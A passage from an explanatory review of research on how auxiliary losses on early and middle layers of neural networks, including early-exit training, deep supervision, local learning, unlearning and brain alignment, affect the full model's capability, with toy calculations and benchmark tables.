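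By contrast, perplexity rose with every increase in the weight. It was 15.37 at a weight of 0.1 and 16.55 when the first exit received a third of the total loss and the last exit two-thirds. These models all had the same amount of extra training, unlike those in the LayerSkip tables, so their perplexities can be compared fairly. By this measure, stronger supervision did reduce capability more, though the reduction was small until the weight was well above 0.1.

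Bae and colleagues did not include a run with a weight of zero, so how much accuracy the model lost under the weakest supervision is unknown. Every final accuracy in the table is above the model's starting 51.7%, but more training would have raised accuracy even without the supervision. When they trained the same converted model without early exits on 60 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, it reached 53.4%. If half of that gain came with the first doubling of the data, a zero-weight run would have scored about 52.5%, in the middle of the three results.

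The seven accuracy tests are also relatively insensitive to capability loss. Most cover common sense or simple science, and LayerSkip barely lowered common-sense scores either. None covers arithmetic, so a loss there could have gone unnoticed.

The looped design may make the trade-off milder than in an ordinary model. The same nine layers produce both predictions, so whatever they learn for the first exit is also available in the second loop. In an ordinary 18-layer model, the upper nine layers have separate weights, which pretraining fitted to the kind of hidden state that layer 9 produced before fine-tuning. Gemma had also lost eight points in the conversion, so some of the abilities that early supervision might have damaged were probably already gone.

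### A toy model of the trade-off

A very simple calculation shows why the first small amounts of supervision can be almost free. Let a single number t stand for all the model's weights. Suppose the last-layer loss is t², which is lowest at t = 0, and the early loss is (t − 1)², which is lowest at t = 1. With a supervision weight of w, training minimises

t² + w(t − 1)²

The derivative, 2t + 2w(t − 1), is zero when t = w/(1 + w). The last-layer loss therefore rises from 0 to (w/(1 + w))², while the early loss falls from 1 to 1/(1 + w)².

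| w | t | Last-layer loss | Early loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last-layer loss is flat around its minimum, so a small move away from it raises the loss only slightly, in proportion to the square of the distance. A sixfold increase in the supervision weight, from 0.05 to 0.3, makes the rise in loss more than twenty times larger.

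The calculation also shows that, at the optimum, lowering the early loss slightly further would raise the last-layer loss by w times as much, where w is the weight. This holds for any two smooth losses, provided that training reaches the minimum of their weighted sum. The possible rise in the last-layer loss therefore depends on the size of the early loss as well as the weight. In Llama 3 8B, LayerSkip training took the middle layer's perplexity from 110,000 to 12.2, a fall of 9.1 in the loss. Even at a weight of 0.05, a fall that large could offset a rise of up to 0.46 in the last-layer loss, enough to take a perplexity of 5.6 to almost 9. That rise is an upper limit, and in practice the full model's average perplexity improved, presumably because most of the middle layer's gain did not require making the last layer worse.

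The toy model gets some details wrong. It can't produce a gain in the last layer at any weight, so if Gemma's 0.2-point improvement at a weight of 0.05 is real, something else must explain it. The toy model also predicts too little harm at low weights relative to high ones. Compared with the run at 0.01, its last-layer loss rises about 25 times as much at 0.3 as at 0.05. In the Gemma runs, log perplexity rose only about six times as much, so the increase was close to proportional to the weight.

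Unfinished training may account for both discrepancies. The toy model assumes that training continues until nothing can improve, but the Gemma runs stopped after a fixed number of tokens, when the last-layer loss could probably still have fallen. In an unfinished run, an added loss changes the direction of every update in proportion to that loss's weight. This slows the last layer's progress where reducing the two losses requires different changes, and can speed it up where the same change reduces both.

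The toy model is also limited by having only one adjustable number. A hidden state contains thousands, and a model may be able to store an early prediction in a part that later layers ignore. The first improvements in early prediction would then reduce capability less than the toy model suggests. Between 0.01 and 0.3, Gemma's first exit made 61% of its accuracy gain by 0.05, while the toy model's early loss makes only 19% of its improvement by that point. This comparison is rough because accuracy and loss are on different scales.

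### The same weight can be harmless or costly

Loss weights are even harder to compare when the target isn't a prediction. In *One Model, Many Depths*, Rout, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wanted models that still work with some layers removed. Their extra loss penalises the squared distance between each layer's update to the hidden state and the average update across all layers. If every layer made the same update, the hidden state would move in a straight line, and repeating the last update could replace the missing layers.

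The experiments used small image and weather models trained from random weights, so they show how the penalty affects learning a task and don't measure retention. The penalty reduced accuracy most in a 12-layer model that sorts satellite images of clouds into 11 categories. With a penalty weight of only 0.001, the model's accuracy at full depth fell from 88.48% to 84.29%. The test set has about 20,900 images, so this is roughly 875 more mistakes, too many to be explained by the choice of test images. A model trained with layer dropout instead scored 87.36%.

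A model that enlarges blurry images of handwritten digits tolerated a weight a million times higher. Its image quality stayed between 17.45 and 17.54 decibels at every weight from 0 to 1,000, then fell to 16.88 at 10,000 and 16.76 at 100,000. At a billion, quality was 14.16, and the model produced nearly the same image whether it used one layer or all 12. The curve has the same shape as the toy model's, but the drop comes at weights that would be far too high for the cloud images.

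This is partly because the penalty depends on the size of the updates, which a network can shrink. In models that forecast air temperature three hours ahead, update lengths were roughly 50 to 400 in the unconstrained model and 25 to 30 in the constrained models. The constrained models' updates also lined up in direction, so the constraint did more than shrink them. Forecasting error rose by 0.7% at a penalty weight of 0.1, 5% at 1 and 11% at 10.

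The penalty can even improve accuracy. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a penalty weight of 0.1 raised accuracy at full depth from 42.3% to 45.8%. The constraint may have kept the model from fitting accidental details of a fairly small training set, which would be less useful for a language model trained on billions of tokens.

In the digit-enlarging model, the effect of the weight became erratic once Rout and colleagues removed layers. With six of its 12 layers removed, the unconstrained model scored 11.5 decibels. A weight of 1 lowered this to 8.4, a weight of 100 gave 9.5, and a weight of 10,000 gave 12.8. A developer who tried only weights of 1 and 100 would have concluded that the method makes shortened models worse. At full depth, all three weights would have looked as if they did little or no harm.

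### An early loss that didn't help the early layers

A loss on an early layer doesn't always improve that layer's predictions. It did in *LayerSkip* and in the looped Gemma, but in *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026) found a case where fine-tuning with such a loss apparently made early predictions worse. They attached a small classifier to each layer of four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained them to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Their method saves computation by processing a review one sentence at a time, using more layers with each sentence, and stopping once the prediction's confidence is high enough.

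The study compared training only the classifiers on a frozen backbone with also fine-tuning the model using LoRA. In the LoRA runs, the last layer's loss had a weight of 0.8 and each earlier layer's loss had a weight of 0.1. For Gemma-3n-E4B, which has 35 layers, the 34 earlier weights add up to 3.4, so the last layer gets only 19% of the total weight. Weights that rise quadratically with depth, as in LayerSkip, gave comparable results.

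On reviews with three possible labels, fine-tuning raised Gemma's best accuracy from 74% to 78%. But when Hůla and colleagues plotted accuracy as the model worked through more sentences and layers, the fine-tuned model beat the frozen model, whose layers were left unchanged, only in the later part. It did worse in the earlier part, even though its training had penalised early mistakes.

This could happen because all later layers depend on an early layer's output. Of the 31 losses that train layer 5, only one scores the prediction made there. The other 30 score predictions made at later layers. If lowering those losses requires different changes to layer 5 than lowering its own loss, training can make its output more useful to later layers but its own predictions worse.

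However, the training set-ups also differed in other ways. The classifiers on the frozen model were trained for 20 passes through the data, while those on the fine-tuned model had only two, at a higher learning rate, and were trained on averages over partial reviews instead of whole ones. Some of the early classifiers may therefore have been undertrained. The plot also combines early layers with early sentences, so it can't show whether the early layers would have done worse on complete reviews. Retraining both sets of classifiers in the same way, with the fine-tuned model's weights now frozen, would separate the effect of changes in the hidden states from the effect of how well the classifiers were trained.

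## Why would a demand on early layers harm the full model?

Perhaps full models lose ability because an early layer learns to predict better but becomes a worse starting point for the layers above it. This would be the reverse of the trade-off in Hůla and colleagues' Gemma experiment.

Supervising early layers could harm the full model in four ways. The early layers may discard information that later layers need. The early-layer loss and the final-layer loss may require opposite changes to the same weights. A pretrained model's early layers may be so far from producing a readable prediction that training them to produce one disrupts all the later layers. The training may also overwrite knowledge that the early layers store. The clearest experiments on the first two used image networks trained from scratch. The evidence on the last two comes from pretrained language models, but mostly from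 models without early supervision.

### Discarded information

An early layer normally passes on information that it can't use itself. For example, a maths problem might begin "Tom has 12 apples". At the token "12", the exact number hardly matters for predicting "apples", but the model needs it later to work out the answer. An early-exit loss at layer 5 rewards the model for predicting "apples" from layer 5's hidden state at that token. It rewards keeping the number only to the extent that the first five layers can use it to predict later tokens. If layer 5's hidden states no longer contain the number, later layers can't recover it, because they get information about the text only through those states.

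Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, call this information collapse. They studied it in ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network whose layers add corrections to their input, much as a transformer's do. They split the network into modules of equal depth and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each module had its own classifier and loss, and no gradient passed from one module back to another, so early modules were not trained to be useful to later ones. The whole network did worse as the number of modules increased. The last column shows the effect of InfoPro, a loss that Wang and colleagues designed to prevent the collapse.

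| Number of modules | Test error, separate losses | Test error with InfoPro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 7.37% | |
| 2 | 10.30% | 7.76% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 12.75% |

To find the cause, the researchers froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's output. The split networks' early layers did far better than the ordinary network's, but their later layers added little, and the ordinary network overtook them in the deeper layers.

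They then estimated how much information each layer retained. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden state h and an input image x, it is

I(h, x) = H(x) − H(x | h)

where H(x) is the uncertainty about the image and H(x | h) is what remains once h is known. Nobody can compute this exactly for photographs, so Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the hidden state and used its error as a guide. To estimate the information about the correct category, they trained a fresh network to classify the image from the hidden state alone.

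In the ordinary network, information about the category stayed level through all the layers, while information about the image fell gradually as the network dropped irrelevant detail. In the split networks, both fell sharply within the first few modules. Their early layers made the category easier for a linear classifier to extract, but a more powerful classifier could extract less from them than from the ordinary network's early layers.

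InfoPro adds the decoder's reconstruction error to each module's classification loss, so discarding information about the image raises the module's loss. With 16 modules, it removed about two-thirds of the extra error. Extra computation alone did much less. In a 110-layer version with 16 modules, a deeper network that used as much computation as InfoPro lowered the error from 18.92% to 17.35%, while InfoPro lowered it to 9.90%.

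In the second part of the repair, Wang and colleagues replaced each module's linear classifier with a small network and a loss that groups images of the same category together. With eight modules, either part alone reduced the error from 21.19% to between 14% and 16%. Some of the harm therefore came from requiring an answer that a very simple classifier could read.

In *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) also trained image networks in isolated parts, but they passed each part's output through a few extra layers before making a prediction. These layers were modelled on the ones that come next in the main network. A 110-layer ResNet trained this way in 55 parts reached 93.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a reconstruction loss, against 94.61% with ordinary training. InfoPro reached 86.95% in their tests. An early layer can apparently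 keep what later layers need if further layers process its output before the prediction is made. LayerSkip's early-exit loss has no such layers and applies the output head directly to the early layer's output.

Collapse should be much milder in LayerSkip than in these experiments because LayerSkip's last-layer loss still sends gradients to every layer, so training rewards the early layers for keeping what the last one needs. Llama 3 8B's full-model perplexity on ordinary text also improved, which suggests that its early layers had not lost much that matters for most tokens. They could still have lost details that matter only occasionally, such as exact numbers. If so, a separate network should recover the numbers in a maths problem less accurately from the middle layer after LayerSkip training than before it. Elhoushi and colleagues report no such test.

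### Opposite changes to the same weights

A single early classifier can harm the full model even when the final loss trains the whole network. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017), Huang, Chen and colleagues added one early classifier to a ResNet, testing six evenly spaced depths separately and weighting the early and final losses equally. On CIFAR-100, the final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, with larger drops when the early classifier was closer to the input.

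One possible cause is gradient conflict. Suppose that two weights in an early layer affect both losses. The gradient of the last-layer loss is (2, 1), so lowering either weight would reduce that loss. The gradient of the early loss is (−3, 1), so that loss falls when the first weight rises and the second falls. With equal weighting, training follows the sum, (−1, 2). For a small step, the change in the last-layer loss depends on the product of this sum with the last-layer gradient:

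2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0

The step doesn't improve the last layer at all. With a supervision weight of w, the result is

fall in last-layer loss = step size × (5 − 5w)

At a weight of 0.1, the last layer improves 10% more slowly than it would alone. At 1 it stops improving, and above 1 it gets worse.

Gradient size matters as well as direction. A pretrained model's last-layer loss is already low, so the average gradient of that loss is probably small on data like its pretraining text. The loss at an untrained early exit can have a much larger gradient. Early in fine-tuning, the early-exit loss could therefore determine most of the update to the shared weights, even with a low supervision weight.

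In language models, the evidence for gradient conflict is mostly indirect. *M2R2* (2025), which proposes a method for faster text generation, describes it as a frequent problem in early-exit training, where the gradients from different exits may not align. To avoid this, the method trains a small set of added weights using only the gradient from the nearest exit. An output head shared by every exit has the same problem, and Ilager and colleagues warn that sharing it can reduce performance to some extent. Elhoushi and colleagues saw last-layer accuracy drop when they supervised every layer at once, which is consistent with gradient conflict but also with the other explanations.

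The small gains at both exits of the looped Gemma model suggest that two losses on the same weights don't have to conflict. In a network with billions of weights, two unrelated gradients are almost perpendicular, so a small step along one barely affects the other loss. Strong opposition between the gradients therefore needs a cause, which could be discarded information.

Huang and colleagues favour this explanation, suggesting that the early classifier makes early layers produce features suited to its own predictions and collapses information that later layers could have used. They support this with DenseNet, where every layer receives the separate outputs of all earlier ones. DenseNet was also trained on two losses, but its final accuracy fell much less and hardly depended on the early classifier's position. If one layer discards information, a later layer can still get it from the output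 of the layer before. However, these direct connections also make the final classifier less dependent on any one layer's weights, so the comparison can't rule out gradient conflict.

A transformer is closer to the ResNet than to DenseNet, because its later layers have no separate copy of earlier hidden states. Old content survives unless a correction cancels it, which seems to happen routinely. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the direction of each layer's correction with that of the existing hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B. After the first few layers, the corrections in the first half of the network mostly pointed against the existing state, which suggests erasure. Around the middle, they switched to reinforcing it. Early layers therefore already have ways of erasing information, and an early loss could strengthen them.

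### Distance from a readable prediction

Elhoushi and colleagues attribute the larger drops in Llama 3 to its early layers, which started out worse at predicting tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the 8B model's original middle-layer perplexity of 110,000 on Wikipedia text was hardly better than guessing every token with equal probability. On program code, its perplexity was 295,000, which is worse than equal-probability guessing. Llama 2 7B's middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia was only 1,900. The difference is partly due to Llama 2's smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but its middle layer was still far better than equal-probability guessing.

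A layer with high perplexity here may still contain useful information in a form that the output head can't decode. Changing that form disrupts the later layers, because pretraining fitted them to it. If LayerSkip training changes layer 16 so that the head can decode its output, layers 17 to 32 receive input unlike what they were trained on and have to adapt. A larger change requires more adaptation, and the model may lose some abilities if training ends before the later layers have fully adapted.

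Pretraining seems to increase this distance. Elhoushi and colleagues pretrained a 24-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model three times, on about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more tokens, the last layer's perplexity on code fell as expected, but layer 12's rose drastically. An early-exit loss prevented the rise, and layer dropout reduced it. All three runs had the same number of steps, so the runs with more tokens also used larger batches, which may have contributed to the rise. The result fits the difference between the Llama models, since Llama 3 was trained on several times as much text as Llama 2.

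Wei and colleagues found a similar trend in Pythia-12B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Early in training, the similarity between each layer's output and the last layer's rose fairly steadily with depth. At the final checkpoint, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose only near the last layer. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, whose predictions approached their final form at later layers than the base model's did.

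Wei and colleagues also found that larger models usually suit early exit better, but even a large model's early layers may not give accurate next-token predictions. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, read next-token predictions directly from each of the 64 layers of OLMo2-32B. Accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose to more than 60% on MMLU text in the last 14.

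If distance is the cause, the same early-exit training should do more damage to a late Pythia checkpoint than to an early one, and more to a chat model than to its base model. The four LayerSkip models offer only a rough test because they also differ in size and training data. Llama 2 13B had the lowest middle-layer perplexity on Wikipedia and lost the least, while Llama 3.2 1B had the highest and lost the most, as the explanation predicts. But Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B lost the same share of their MMLU margin above guessing, although their perplexities differed by a factor of nearly 60. Heavier supervision of the 7B model may explain why it lost as much as the 8B model.

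Early supervision can evidently do harm without moving a model away from a pretrained state, because it harmed the image networks, which were never pretrained. In language models, that movement may add to the damage.

### Overwritten knowledge

Early layers may also hold much of what the model knows. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, looked for this knowledge with causal tracing. They add noise to some of the input tokens, which makes the correct answer less likely. They then restore the clean value at one layer and one token, and measure how much the probability of the answer recovers:

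effect = p(answer | noisy input, one value restored) − p(answer | noisy input)

Each layer's score is the sum of these effects over the tokens of the correct answer, averaged over many examples. In Llama 2 7B, the highest scores were in the lower layers for common sense, maths and code. In versions fine-tuned on maths or code, the scores moved towards the higher layers.

Causal tracing probably overstates how much knowledge the lowest layers store. Near the input, a hidden state is still close to the token, so restoring it mostly removes the noise before later layers use it. The answer would recover even if the relevant fact were stored in a later layer. This doesn't explain why the scores moved upwards after fine-tuning.

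Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by training only some of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. When they fine-tuned the lowest two on maths problems, the model's MMLU score fell from 43.95% to 40.37%, while its score on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, stayed at 3.29%. Fine-tuning the top two instead left MMLU almost unchanged at 43.85% and raised AddSub to 13.42%. Changing the lowest layers can therefore harm a pretrained language model, even when the loss is computed at the last layer.

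However, the damage did not grow with the number of layers trained. Training the lowest six layers gave an MMLU score of 41.71%, slightly better than training two, and raised AddSub to 11.14%. If the damage depended only on how many knowledge-bearing layers were trained, training six should have done at least as much damage as training two. The two layers may have had to change more because their position made the task hard to learn. An early-exit loss near the input could have a similar effect, since it also requires a few layers to perform a task they can't do well.

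If early supervision overwrites stored facts, factual recall should suffer most, but it didn't in LayerSkip's results. The table shows the share of its original score that the full model lost on each of two recall tests and on GSM8K.

| Model | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B | no loss | no loss | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 17% |

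Arithmetic declined more than recall in all three models. Zhang and colleagues' tracing also placed mathematical knowledge in the lower layers, so overwriting it could explain the GSM8K losses. But the tracing placed common-sense knowledge there too, and LayerSkip training barely changed common-sense scores. The common-sense tests may be easier to pass with damaged knowledge. If they aren't, the location of knowledge alone can't explain which abilities suffer.

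### Which layers ordinary fine-tuning changes

Overwriting in the early layers also seems to conflict with evidence that ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019) cites this finding from earlier work and reports that, on most tasks, training only the last quarter of the layers came within 10% of the quality of training all of them.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions using a similarity score that equals 1 when two models treat the same inputs as alike. In OLMo2-32B, the score stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to 0.94 at the last layer. When they fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels from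 the output back to the early layers.

An early loss forces changes in a part of the model that ordinary fine-tuning can largely leave alone. Zhao and colleagues' result therefore provides a baseline for the overwriting explanation, under which the early layers should change more with early supervision than in a matched control. If they don't and the full model still loses ability, overwriting is probably not the cause.

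A small change near the input can also matter more than a larger one near the output, because it passes through every later layer. Zhang and colleagues' MMLU results suggest this. They also found that ordinary LoRA training on maths substantially changed Llama 2 7B's lower layers, unlike the pattern in OLMo2. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different models and different weight matrices.

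Zhao and colleagues also suggest that forgetting happens mainly in the top layers, but their evidence is weak. Replacing the first fifth of OLMo2-13B's base layers with fine-tuned ones lowered MMLU by only 0.1 percentage points, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by only 0.2. They measure retained knowledge by perplexity on two sets of instructions. On one set, perplexity was 14.65 after training only the top layers, 14.54 after training only the middle layers, and 14.70 after training all the layers. These differences are small, and perplexity can fail to reflect a loss of knowledge or arithmetic, as it did in LayerSkip. If Zhao and colleagues are nevertheless right, ordinary forgetting and the damage from early supervision may occur in different parts of the model.

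### How much later layers depend on early ones

The idea that early layers discard needed information assumes that later layers build on what they receive. Csordás and colleagues tested this by running Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the corrections from later layers changed. These corrections changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second half, although skipping a second-half layer still affected the prediction. The second-half layers seem to refine the prediction mostly independently of one another.

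The contrast between the two halves of the model was sharper for later tokens. The researchers skipped a layer only for the first part of a text and measured the effect on the rest. Skipping a layer in the model's second half made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. Later tokens therefore draw mostly on what the model's first half computes for earlier tokens.

They also looked for signs that models use more layers when a problem needs more steps, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the hidden state of one token at a time with an uninformative average. For simple arithmetic, the replacement affected the answer only when made in layers up to about the middle of the network, whichever step of the calculation the token belonged to. If the model had built each step on the result of the last, tokens for later steps should have mattered in later layers. This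 counts against the idea that early supervision breaks a long chain of reasoning across layers.

Supervision may still make a layer discard information, but the harm should depend on which layer it is. Losing information at layer 24 of 32 should do much less harm than losing it at layer 8, because by layer 24 the model has already used most of what it needs from the text. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect of position in their image networks.

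These results also suggest a more specific explanation for language models, which is that an early-exit loss in the first half trains layers to predict the next token when they would normally also prepare information for later tokens. If so, tasks that rely heavily on earlier text, such as maths problems with written solutions, should suffer more than choosing the likelier ending to a short story. LayerSkip's scores on GSM8K and the common-sense tests fit this prediction, but the evidence that the two halves divide the work this way comes from models without early supervision, and the skipping experiments used only ten problems.

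## Do other constraints on internal states cost ability too?

An early-exit loss trains an early layer to predict the next token, which may not be what the later layers need from it. Other methods train hidden states towards different targets, such as an English translation, a random vector, a brain recording or a state copied from another model. Only some of these methods lower general ability, and the target seems to matter more than the depth of the layer.

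### Making a model work in English

English-centred models such as Llama 2 seem to process a Chinese question in three stages. The lower layers convert it into something like English, the middle layers compute an answer, and the top layers convert the answer back into Chinese. Huo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Non-English Capabilities of English-Centric Large Language Models*, tried to make the first two stages more accurate with a method they call deep supervision fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B on instructions translated into Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic, adding one loss to the lower layers and another to the middle layers.

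Each extra loss has a strict and a loose version. The strict version reads the supervised layer through the model's output head and scores it on English text. The lower layer has to produce the question in English, and the middle layer has to produce the answer in English. The loose version only requires two hidden states to point in the same direction:

loss = 1 − cos(state for the Chinese question, reference state for the English question)

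The reference for the lower layer comes from that same layer, and the reference for the middle layer comes from the model's last layer. Huo and colleagues give the extra losses the same weight as the ordinary loss and include no term to preserve the model's existing behaviour.

To choose the layers, they measured how uncertain the prediction was at each depth. In Llama 2 7B, uncertainty dropped at layer 2 of 32 and again from about layer 15. They then tried the middle-layer loss at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and both versions had their best average score on Chinese tests at layer 15. The strict version did worse at later layers, probably because those layers had begun converting the answer back into Chinese.

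The middle-layer loss didn't lower Llama 2's score on any of eight Chinese tests compared with a matched control. The strict lower-layer loss lowered its scores on two of the tests, from 36.9% to 36.3% and from 64.1% to 63.6%. Huo and colleagues conclude that strong supervision of earlier layers may harm a model's original capabilities. These two drops are weak evidence for that, since the second amounts to about seven questions out of roughly 1,500.

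Translation gives much stronger evidence. The scores below are for Llama 2 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality where higher scores are better.

| Extra loss | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| Lower layer, strict | 36.8 | 64.1 |
| Middle layer, strict | 46.5 | 63.7 |
| Lower layer, loose | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Middle layer, loose | 74.5 | 84.0 |

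The strict losses badly damaged translation into Chinese, while the loose ones improved translation in both directions. Huo and colleagues think that forcing the inner layers to turn Chinese into English weakens the model's ability to translate English into Chinese. They don't show sample translations, so it's unclear whether the model wrote poor Chinese or answered in English.

The strict target may also be partly impossible to meet. Chinese and English sentences differ in length and word order, and the loss formula does not specify which position should predict which English word. If the first position has to predict the first English word, that word may depend on a Chinese word later in the sentence, which the model can't yet access.

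Huo and colleagues report no scores on English benchmarks, so their study can't show whether the model got worse in English, its strongest language. The closest evidence on general knowledge is MMLU in the three other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, both versions of the method scored below the matched control in all three. The largest drop was in Chinese, from 36.4% to 35.3% with the strict losses and 34.4% with the loose ones. In Llama 2, scores fell in Vietnamese but rose in Arabic and Chinese. A loose target can greatly improve translation but may still reduce general knowledge somewhat.

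### Scrambling hidden states on dangerous topics

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, and leave everything else intact. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, do this with representation misdirection, or RMU, which makes the hidden states useless on hazardous text. The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

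Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same layer's state in a frozen copy of the original model, and u is a random direction that stays fixed during training. The coefficient c sets the length of the target vector. The second part penalises any change in the hidden state on ordinary text, for which Li and colleagues use Wikipedia articles. It starts at zero because the two models are identical, and it grows only if training also changes the hidden states on this text. A large α therefore protects the model without preventing the intended change.

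The loss applies at layer 7 of 32 in Zephyr 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and at layer 15 of 60 in Yi 34B. Training changes only the feed-forward weights in that layer and the two before it, and lasts at most 500 steps. The table gives scores before and after training, as percentages except for MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of 10. Guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
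|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
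| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The overall scores barely changed, even though the method replaces some early hidden states with a meaningless vector. The losses were concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr lost all its measurable knowledge of virology, much of which is ordinary medicine. Virology and computer security make up 266 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions but account for nearly half of Zephyr's one-point drop.

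How far the damage spreads depends on the topic. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law from Zephyr, its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics, econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. They attribute the damage to the ordinary text, because Wikipedia articles on general subjects don't help the method distinguish between related subjects. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead attributes it to the disturbance, which alters features indiscriminately even though different kinds of knowledge overlap in the hidden state. It proposes changing only selected features.

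The target's direction seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method pushed hidden states away from those of an expert on the topic and towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues later found that it worked by making the hidden-state vectors very long, and that a random direction did just as well. Further training on the cybersecurity text restored the scores of a model treated with the earlier version, so the knowledge may survive in some form.

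In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) varied the target's length, c, at layer 7 of Zephyr. Larger values removed more hazardous knowledge but significantly lowered MMLU scores. They then kept c at 6.5 and applied the loss at different layers. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. They found that hidden states grow longer with depth and were already longer than the target in the later layers, so the loss never converged there. The difference between layers therefore need not mean that early layers are more fragile.

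When Dang, Pham and colleagues scaled the target to the length of the original hidden state, unlearning worked at most layers. At layer 7, this version lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for the original method in their tests. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general ability, fell to 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for the original method and 58.1% for the untreated model. MMLU therefore fell more over the last 5 points of forgetting (1.8 points) than over the first 35 (1.3 points).

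Average scores can also miss a loss of ability that appears only with certain words. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that an unlearned model can misbehave on an ordinary question that contains even one token from the text it was meant to forget. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model, because the unlearning training links those tokens to the scrambled state wherever they occur. Adding a little random noise to the hidden states of ordinary text during training made the models less sensitive to such tokens without weakening the unlearning.

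### Copying brains and other models

Constraints on hidden states reduce ability in vision models too. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, fine-tuned image-recognition networks to resemble the human and macaque visual systems. For each brain region, they chose the layer whose output best predicted recordings from that region, fitted a linear map from that output to the recordings, and froze the map. They then trained the networks to reduce the map's squared prediction error. To preserve the networks' original skill, they alternated batches of brain data with batches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

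In a small vision transformer, alignment with the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535, where 1 would be a perfect match after allowing for noise in the recordings. Accuracy on the recognition task fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, which is about 6% more mistakes. Alignment also rose and accuracy fell in four other networks, two larger transformers and two convolutional networks. In the small transformer, accuracy fell with each of the six brain datasets, including one that barely improved alignment.

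These results compare the fine-tuned networks with the original ones, not with networks given the same extra ImageNet training without brain data, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the extra training itself. The loss is still surprising, because among networks trained only to recognise images, the more accurate ones also match the brain better. Training directly for a property that correlates with accuracy, such as similarity to the brain, doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

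The main experiments mostly used recordings from higher visual regions, which correspond to deeper layers. Recordings from early visual regions, applied to shallower layers, improved alignment less. Gokce and colleagues suggest that later layers can partly compensate for changes made near the input. If so, an early constraint may do less harm than a late one, at least when the task loss still trains the rest of the network. LoRA kept about 70% of the alignment gain, but that figure doesn't show whether LoRA also kept more of the accuracy.

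In one case, constraining an early layer clearly helped. *Late-to-Early Training* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens. For the first fifth of training, it also trained the third layer's output to point in the same direction as the last layer's output in a much smaller, already trained model. The weight on this added loss started at 0.1 and fell steadily to zero by step 1,500.

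The smaller model averaged 43.6% accuracy across nine tests, against 41.6% for its matched control, and the larger model averaged 45.5%, against 43.3%. About half of the smaller model's gain came from one yes-or-no test on which its control scored below chance. The larger model's gain is better evidence of a general benefit because it improved on all nine tests.

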